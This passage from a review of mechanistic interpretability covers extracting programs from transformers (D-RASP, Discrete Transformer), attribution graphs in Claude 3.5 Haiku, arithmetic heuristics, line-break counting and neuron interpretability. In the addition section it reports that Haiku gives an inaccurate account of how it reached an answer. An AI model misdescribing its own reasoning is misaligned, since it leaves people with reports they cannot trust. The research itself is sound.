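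(x − mean)/σ × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β.

Huang and colleagues prove that, if this replacement is exact, any GPT-2-style transformer can be rewritten as a D-RASP program with the same outputs. At the start, the residual stream is E·token + P·pos, where E contains a vector for each token and P a vector for each position. An attention head multiplies one such sum by its query matrix Q and another by its key matrix K, then takes the dot product of the results. Expanding this product gives four terms, which compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Each term becomes a `select` line. The matrix for comparing tokens with tokens is EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column per token in the vocabulary, regardless of the residual stream's dimension. The head's output also splits into an average of `token` and an average of `pos`. Later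 layers repeat the process with a longer list of variables.

That list grows quickly. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds its own version of every existing variable, so the two starting variables become ten. Splitting the MLP into one function per variable brings the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the total by ten, giving 200, 2,000 and then 20,000 variables after the fourth. Every head also needs a `select` line for each pair of variables it receives, which comes to 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone. The full translation of a four-layer model with four heads per layer is exact, but it has 16,201,616 lines, too many for anyone to read, compared with 56 for a one-layer model.

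### Reducing the program

To shorten the program, the team removes everything that makes little difference to the output. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network, and closing a gate replaces the information that flows through it with a learned constant. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the output probabilities close to the originals. It also learns the constant γ′ for each layer normalisation. The procedure avoids writing out the millions of lines by first pruning connections between whole components and then expanding only what remains.

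The matrices that survive can still be hard to read, so the method tries to replace them with primitives from a library of simple patterns. For example, the identity matrix means "the key equals the query", and the identity matrix shifted by one place means "the key is the position just before the query". The library for element-wise operations includes one primitive that leaves a list unchanged and another that turns its largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. A person has to work out the meaning of the others from plots of the matrix or from sample inputs and outputs, so the interpretation is only partly automatic.

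Huang and colleagues judge a program by its match accuracy, the proportion of inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the original model at every relevant position. They run the pruning with different penalties for open gates, which produces programs of different lengths, and choose the shortest with a match accuracy of at least 90%. This threshold is a judgement call, and it means the program's predictions can differ from the model's on up to one input in ten.

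### Two extracted programs

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The team trained a one-layer model and a four-layer model to do it, and pruning reduced both translations, 56 lines and more than 16 million, to equivalent programs of three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Line 1 has an empty list of selectors, so it gives every position the same weight. As a result, `a1` contains each token's share of the input so far. The string "obro", with a marker at each end, has six tokens. The share of "o" is 2/6, while "b" and "r" have 1/6 each. Line 2 uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the markers. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, so the model outputs "o". The steps are the same for a string of 100 letters.

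Another task is to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Without the special rules for markers, the program extracted from a two-layer model looks like this:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=bias)
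7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has already copied 14 and 23. At each position, lines 1 and 2 store the previous token in `a1`, so `a1` is 23 at the position of the 6. The current token is also 23. Line 3 selects a position where `a1` equals the current token, which here is the position of the 6. Line 4 retrieves the 6, and the model writes it next. The bias in line 6 makes the model end the list when it has no number left to copy.

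This is the induction circuit that continues "Marie" with "Curie", but here an automatic procedure recovered it from the weights. The numbers must be unique. If 23 occurred twice, followed by 6 in one place and 9 in the other, line 3 would select both positions and line 4 would return a mixture of 6 and 9.

For lists in which numbers may repeat but pairs may not, the team extracted different programs from the same model at two points in its training. At step 3,300, the program compared the current token and the previous token separately and added the scores. By the end of training, the MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and the model searched for a match using that variable. Both versions copied long lists almost perfectly, so testing the outputs would not have revealed that the algorithm had changed.

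### Why a program can cover inputs that a circuit does not

A circuit usually comes from a narrow set of prompts, so its parts may be tied to particular positions. In the copying task, the next number could follow a match anywhere in the list, so a circuit for a list of four numbers would need connections from all four positions to the output, and a list of five would need another. The program replaces these connections with a single line that searches every position for a match. It also gives the condition for a match, which a circuit diagram leaves out.

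The team also trained ten models on the most-frequent-letter task, changing only the random starting weights. Pruning left seven different graphs of components, but all ten models yielded the same program. A program doesn't depend on which head performs each step, so it can describe what these models have in common.

The team trained its models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measured match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. The program also predicts how the model behaves on longer inputs, but those predictions still need testing.

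Match accuracy compares only outputs. D-RASP programs are still better supported than programs fitted to outputs alone, because their variables come from translating the network's weights and the pruning intervenes on the network. The support is weaker where the method replaces the original MLPs with newly trained functions. Interchange interventions on variables such as `a1` would test the programs more directly.

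For ten of the 21 models the team examined, every pruning run that passed the 90% threshold led to the same program. For 17 of the 21, each run's graph either contained the published graph or was contained in it. These results make it less likely that the programs arose by chance in a particular pruning run, although all the runs used the same method.

### What the failures suggest

The team tried 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each language, the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

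| | Models that generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These figures are for the model that generalised best on each task. The three algorithmic tasks without length generalisation were copying a list with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even or odd). The best addition model was right on only half of its test inputs even at training lengths, so it may not have learned any general method.

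Huang and colleagues see the failures as evidence that transformers unable to handle longer inputs probably rely on heuristics that no short program describes. They tested this with six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When the program only had to match the model on short inputs, the method worked for three of the six. It still failed for the other three, even though their answers at those lengths were almost always right, so correct answers don't show that a model uses a simple algorithm.

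But an extraction can also fail because of the method. In the five languages where the models generalised but the method failed, it failed because it could not replace layer normalisation with a constant scale. One was the language of balanced brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, where the models used similar algorithms. A short program therefore probably exists for depth three too, and this particular model probably used the varying scale.

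The link between generalising and being decompilable is also looser than it appears in the table. When the team trained ten models per task from different random starts, all ten generalised on copying lists with unique pairs, but the method worked for only seven. On a task that interleaves three votes between zeros and ones, the method worked for two models, although none of the ten met the standard for generalising. Making a program easier to read can also make it less faithful to the model. For another model trained on the voting task, replacing matrices with primitives reduced the match accuracy from 92% to 80%.

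### Changing the architecture instead

Another option is to design the network so that extraction is easy. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer, which builds on *Learning Transformer Programs*. An ordinary residual stream mixes all contributions together, but the Discrete Transformer's is a list of separate numbers to which each component appends its result.

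During training, a setting called the temperature falls gradually and turns soft choices into definite ones. By the end, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP takes two numbers from the list and computes a third. The extraction procedure checks whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. For each MLP, it searches for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs. It then works backwards from the network's output, substituting these descriptions until only the original inputs are left.

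One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contained coefficients such as −0.56 and 3.57, but it simplified to

y = x_now + x_before − 2 × x_now × x_before.

This gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for two zeros, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for a one and a zero, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two ones, so it is correct in every case.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with integer values, compared with 21 for MIPS. Their errors were also small on five tasks with continuous values, such as a falling object's height. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it needs discrete hidden states. However, the team left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

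The design also influences which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally used its MLP to compute x_before + ReLU(x_now − x_before). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, attention learned to find and copy the larger number. This control could help scientists who want a certain kind of formula. But a program from a Discrete Transformer describes that network, and a standard transformer trained on the same task may work differently. D-RASP requires more effort and fails more often, but it explains a network trained without extraction in mind.

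### What control flow can these programs express?

Sequence is the easiest form of control flow to express, since all the extracted programs run their steps in a fixed order. In a transformer, the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another.

Branching takes an indirect form in D-RASP. The language has no instruction that skips a step, so a program computes its variables everywhere and lets a threshold decide which result counts. The program for brackets nested up to four deep works this way. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the string so far. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share is one divided by the length. Another opening bracket may follow only if

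share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start marker.

After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1, so another opening bracket may follow. After four opening brackets, both sides equal 4/5, so a fifth may not follow.

Repetition is harder to express in D-RASP because no line can pass its result back to itself, even though each line applies to every position at once and `aggregate` can combine information from all of them. For example, a recurrent network can solve parity by flipping one stored bit whenever it reads a 1, and MIPS extracted a perfectly accurate program for this task. A transformer that averages over the input has to work from the share of 1s. Each additional 1 reverses the answer but changes the share less in longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their network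 may need more layers to carry a state along longer sequences.

A transformer can still be part of a loop if it writes its answer one token at a time. In one of the D-RASP tasks, the model receives 12 and 16 and must write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. A programmer would use a loop that adds one until it reaches the upper limit. The extracted program has a matrix that maps each number to the next, and a rule for stopping when the input contains no larger number. The repetition happens outside the network, which runs again after each token and reads what it has written so far.

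Huang and colleagues also show that D-RASP programs that ignore positions, round their numbers and use suitably restricted matrices can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. Earlier theoretical work had found that C-RASP cannot express the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so these D-RASP programs can't express it either. Recognising these strings means finding the most recent 0 or 1, however many 2s have followed it, and counts alone don't reveal the order of the symbols. This is one of the five languages where a model generalised but the extraction failed. The model may have used a method outside C-RASP, or the test strings may have been too easy to show whether it had learned the full rule.

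None of these methods finds reusable sub-procedures like the cash register's `add_column`. In the counting program, two attention heads do almost the same job, but the code has separate lines and matrices for each. The Discrete Transformer's program for adding the last two numbers fetches the previous number twice and multiplies the second copy by 0.01. A programmer would remove the duplication or turn it into a function, but the extraction methods leave most of that work to the reader.

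## What algorithmic structure has been found inside large models?

Since program extraction works best on small networks, researchers who study large language models tend to start with a narrower question, such as why a model produced a particular word. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing the computation behind a word as an attribution graph. The nodes are mostly features, and the edges show how much one node contributes to another. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released in October 2024.

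### Building and testing an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its neurons serve as the features. A penalty during training keeps most of them inactive at any one time, which makes it more likely that each responds to a single recognisable concept. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations a_ℓ of the features and the imitated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

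a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and training adjusts the matrices E and D. A feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features that carry the same concept from layer to layer.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. In a smaller, 18-layer language model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back the error at each layer and token. They also fix the attention weights and layer-normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it could still produce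 that output by a different mechanism.

With those parts fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5 to the input of t. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes".

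Because the graph describes the replacement model, its edges are only hypotheses about the original. Researchers test them by suppressing or activating a supernode in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to planning rhymes. The researchers report that it provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

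### Two-step recall

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could work it out in sequence:

```
state = state_of("Dallas")
answer = capital_of(state)
```

The attribution graph supports the sequence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

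A more direct test is to change the value of `state`. The team took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, so the substitution may not work equally well for every place. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip the state, so the two-line program is only part of the explanation.

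### Declining to answer as a branch

Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and answered that it could find no record of such a person. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graphs suggest a default with an exception:

```
decline = True
if the name or question is familiar:
    decline = False
```

A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for known people and known answers inhibit this group. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing two prompts, because a standard attribution graph shows only active features and would not show a suppressed response.

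When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

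The branch also helps explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The program's condition therefore seems to depend on whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer. As in the bracket-matching programs that Huang and colleagues extracted, the network runs both branches. Both responses receive support, and the stronger one determines the output.

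### Addition by parallel paths

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using an approximate path and an exact one. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The exact path needs an intermediate feature that responds specifically to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues show why a feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Each number makes its own contribution to the feature's input, which is therefore f(a) + g(b). Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

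[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)],

at least one of the pairs on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem and work like entries in an addition table.

Interventions supported the separation between the paths. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole exact path but left the approximate one mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the match with 98 may be partly luck. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph showed the same parallel paths as before.

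### Algorithm or collection of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models add without an algorithm. They tested four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, on short problems with the four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that preserved 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with their averages. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to produce the correct answers.

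The researchers then compared each neuron's activity with simple rules, or heuristics. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. It helps the model answer 226 − 68 = 158, and so do neurons with unrelated rules. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. When they removed all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by its rule, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still solved many of these problems because other heuristics supported the same answer.

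Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Unlike a correct algorithm, it makes mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than problems it got right, but the heuristics for the wrong ones gave slightly less total support to the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of mechanism explained most of the model's arithmetic accuracy from the earliest training stage at which it was good at arithmetic.

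Ameisen and colleagues found similar but more organised rules in Haiku. Simple features feed into the addition table, which feeds into features for the sum, so they describe a "graph of heuristics". They still see several partial estimates instead of one coherent program, but partial estimates can form a valid algorithm. For example, a rough estimate that is always within four of the true sum, combined with the correct final digit, gives the right answer every time. The models' methods look like heuristics because their estimates are less reliable than this and some rules do not apply to all the cases they should.

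Other researchers report more conventional procedures. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) traces multi-digit addition in LLaMA-3-8B layer by layer. It also cites studies that found attention heads for routing carries, and separate stages for adding columns and passing on the carry. A model's procedure may depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. All four models in the 2024 study read numbers such as 226 as one token, which makes column-by-column addition harder. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with one token per digit could work differently. Claims about carries also need careful tests, because Sutter and colleagues produced a convincing but false carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B.

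Similar representations do not settle the question either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of language model have wave-like number representations, but that these can function in fundamentally different ways from model to model. A better test is to compare the candidate explanations directly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for quantities with units, measuring how well each candidate, including the correct rule, predicts the model's answers and aligns with the model under intervention. The evidence favoured heuristics that treat the number and the unit separately. Given 2 kilometres and 500 metres, such heuristics could favour 500 as the larger number and kilometres as the larger unit, without converting either quantity.

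### Sub-procedures, variable binding and loops

Some features for addition work like sub-procedures that larger tasks can reuse. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and its year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also pass 9 on for multiplication when other features indicate that the calculation has another step.

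*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents stronger evidence for a shared procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama computes an ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts it to month 2, February, rather than doing modular addition in one step, as small transformers can. It uses the same addition mechanism for hours and days, then converts the sum to a cycle of 24 or 7. The study isolated 28 neurons that contribute to this mechanism, but it covers only addition problems in one model.

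Haiku also seems to have something like a procedure with separate arguments for giving the opposite of a word. The researchers used equivalent prompts in English, French and Chinese and could change three things independently:

- Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
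- Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

The first change required six times the natural activation of the synonym features, so the real procedure may be less neatly divided than these results suggest.

Variable binding, or keeping track of which value belongs to which name, is harder to see in attribution graphs. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The model has to connect the year with the letter, probably through attention. But attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the graph shows little more than that features at option B promote the answer "B". Ameisen and colleagues found features that mark the correct option, and conjecture that a shared tag, or "binding ID", might link each letter to its year. Holding attention fixed also hides how an induction circuit finds the word to repeat.

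There is less evidence of loops. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found recursive reasoning in language models, but only to a limited depth. An attribution graph covers the computation of only one token, so it cannot show loops that run through the model's own output, such as those in the counting task that Huang and colleagues studied.

### From single prompts to general procedures

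A graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show how the model adds other numbers. One way to generalise is to use the part of each connection between features that is the same for every prompt, called its weight here. These weights can be misleading, because two features that are never active together may have a large weight between them. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from the features for both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside such narrow domains, the team found the weights hard to interpret, partly because they leave out effects that pass through attention.

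Other work makes graphs easier to produce and compare. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a software library for building and testing graphs on open models, and has been tried on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes with less human labour, and *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks across many graphs for structural patterns that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. The labels, groups and statistical patterns these projects produce do not yet amount to a program with variables and control flow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to images but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

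### Counting characters to break a line

The most detailed general procedure from Haiku explains how it decides where to break a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published the work in October 2025. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put new ones in at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. This requires counting, because the model receives tokens and not individual characters. Written as a program, the procedure is roughly:

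```
count = characters since the last line break
width = characters in earlier lines
remaining = width - count
if length(next_word) > remaining:
    break the line
```

In one prompt, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line.

The model stores the count along a twisting curve that lies mostly within six dimensions, although a linear probe can read the count almost perfectly from the activations. Ten features are each active on one stretch of the curve, and these stretches overlap. The line width lies on a similar curve, and an attention head compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other.

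In a simplified picture, counts and widths lie on a circle, with 2° per character, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates the count by 16° lines it up with the width, so their dot product is largest when exactly eight characters remain. The same rotation works for any width on the circle, because only the difference matters. On a straight line, the product of count and width would grow with both numbers. The model's curve bends more than a circle, which makes nearby counts easier to tell apart. Combining several heads with different rotations gives a precise estimate of the remaining space.

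Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the character count in parallel rather than in a loop. They base the estimate on the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Near the end of the model, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

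To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Deleting them greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also misled the model by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose. In records of code changes, where this string is a marker, some counting heads attend to it as they would to a line break. They attended to it in the prose too, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

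These tests cover many texts and widths, so the procedure is better supported than one based on a single graph. It is still incomplete because the researchers did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one width. They also needed the features to discover which quantities to look for, and then found the curves by hand. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in other models, but automatic labels often missed what the features do in counting.

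### An algorithm exported from a biological model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, took an algorithm out of a model to use it as a separate tool. scGPT is a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. An automated search found that some of its weights arrange blood and immune cells by their development, from stem cells to mature types, in a space of about eight to ten dimensions. The extraction has three stages:

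1. **Frozen operator.** The method takes 1,200-by-1,200 matrices from scGPT's attention heads and averages them over early, middle and late layers. For a cell with gene activity x, it computes x(A_early − A_mid) and x(A_mid − A_late), which together give 2,400 numbers. This stage involves no training.
2. **Learned adaptor.** A small linear map reduces these to ten numbers. Kendiukhov trained it so that distances between cells match the number of developmental steps between their types in a reference scheme.
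3. **Task readout.** Further small models use the ten numbers to classify cells or put them in developmental order.

The data came from Tabula Sapiens, a collection of human cells. Kendiukhov trained one version of the adaptor on 6,925 cells and tested it on 564,253 separate cells from 21 donors, using 88 splits that kept training and test donors apart. The table compares it with the best standard method on each measure. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a random cell of one type above a random cell of the other, balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across classes, and macro-F1 also accounts for false positives.

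| Measure | Extracted algorithm | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental order (size of rank correlation) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
| Two kinds of T cell (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Monocytes and macrophages (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (Scanpy-DPT) |
| Branch of development (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw gene activity) |
| Stage of development (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene activity) |
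| Branch of development (macro-F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Stage of development (macro-F1) | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |

The extracted algorithm's clearest advantage is in developmental order, but its adaptor learned from the same kind of reference scheme that defines the correct order in the test. Palantir infers the order from the cells' gene activity without that training, so the comparison does not isolate scGPT's contribution. A comparison with a larger network trained on scGPT's ordinary outputs provides better evidence. The extracted algorithm did significantly better than that network on six of eight classification measures, with about a thousandth as many trainable parameters.

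"Algorithm" here means a reusable calculation, mainly a series of matrix multiplications, without named intermediate steps or branches. Kendiukhov made this calculation easier to interpret by reducing it to a single attention head and then to 64 factors. Four of these factors accounted for 66.2% of the total effect of removing factors one at a time, and they correspond to groups of genes typical of particular blood and immune cells. These removals tested the exported calculation, so only interventions on scGPT itself could establish whether the model uses the same structure to predict gene activity.

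## Can a complete high-level description be reached for the largest models?

Each algorithm that researchers have found so far in large language models covers one kind of behaviour, such as adding small numbers or breaking lines of text, and finding them took a great deal of human work. A complete description would have to cover everything a model does, and researchers disagree about which parts to build it from. Much of the field had given up on using neurons by 2023, but in late 2026 the AI company Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern models are understandable. Meanwhile, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were moving away from trying to explain whole models.

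### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, a network could give every feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others, but not align those directions with individual neurons.

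Superposition is possible because directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular to be useful. Two neurons can hold three features, A, B and C, if the features point in directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading A gives 1, while reading B or C gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. When both B and C are present, the activations are (−1, 0), and reading B or C gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activation depends on all three features.

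A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It translates the activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of f). The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. After training, each column of D is the direction of one feature. The cross-layer transcoder behind Anthropic's attribution graphs is similar, but it predicts the output of the MLPs instead of reconstructing its own input.

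An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so a description built from these features leaves something out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for a single layer, and a complete description would have to cover many layers.

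Features can also look meaningful when they are not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

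### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread the original examples in InceptionV1, which he had helped find. One example seemed to show the network spreading a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, so the network was not storing anything there. He also now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

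In Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added architectural improvements developed since InceptionV1, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if a shortage of neurons caused superposition.

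Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron detects one feature. It then comes to detect related features as well, some of which no longer resemble the original. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last would conclude that the neuron was polysemantic.

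In current language models, a neuron usually multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the other 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier language model as interpretable.

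The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against relying on the exact number. But a sympathetic reader can find a connection between almost any two topics, so the estimate is weak evidence until somebody tests whether the descriptions predict what neurons do.

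*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found contrary evidence in AlexNet, another early image network. Its neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That result also fits Cammarata's view, since he blames the architecture of older networks for their confusing neurons.

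### Testing the neurons of language models

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the team kept only the 320 most active neurons and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

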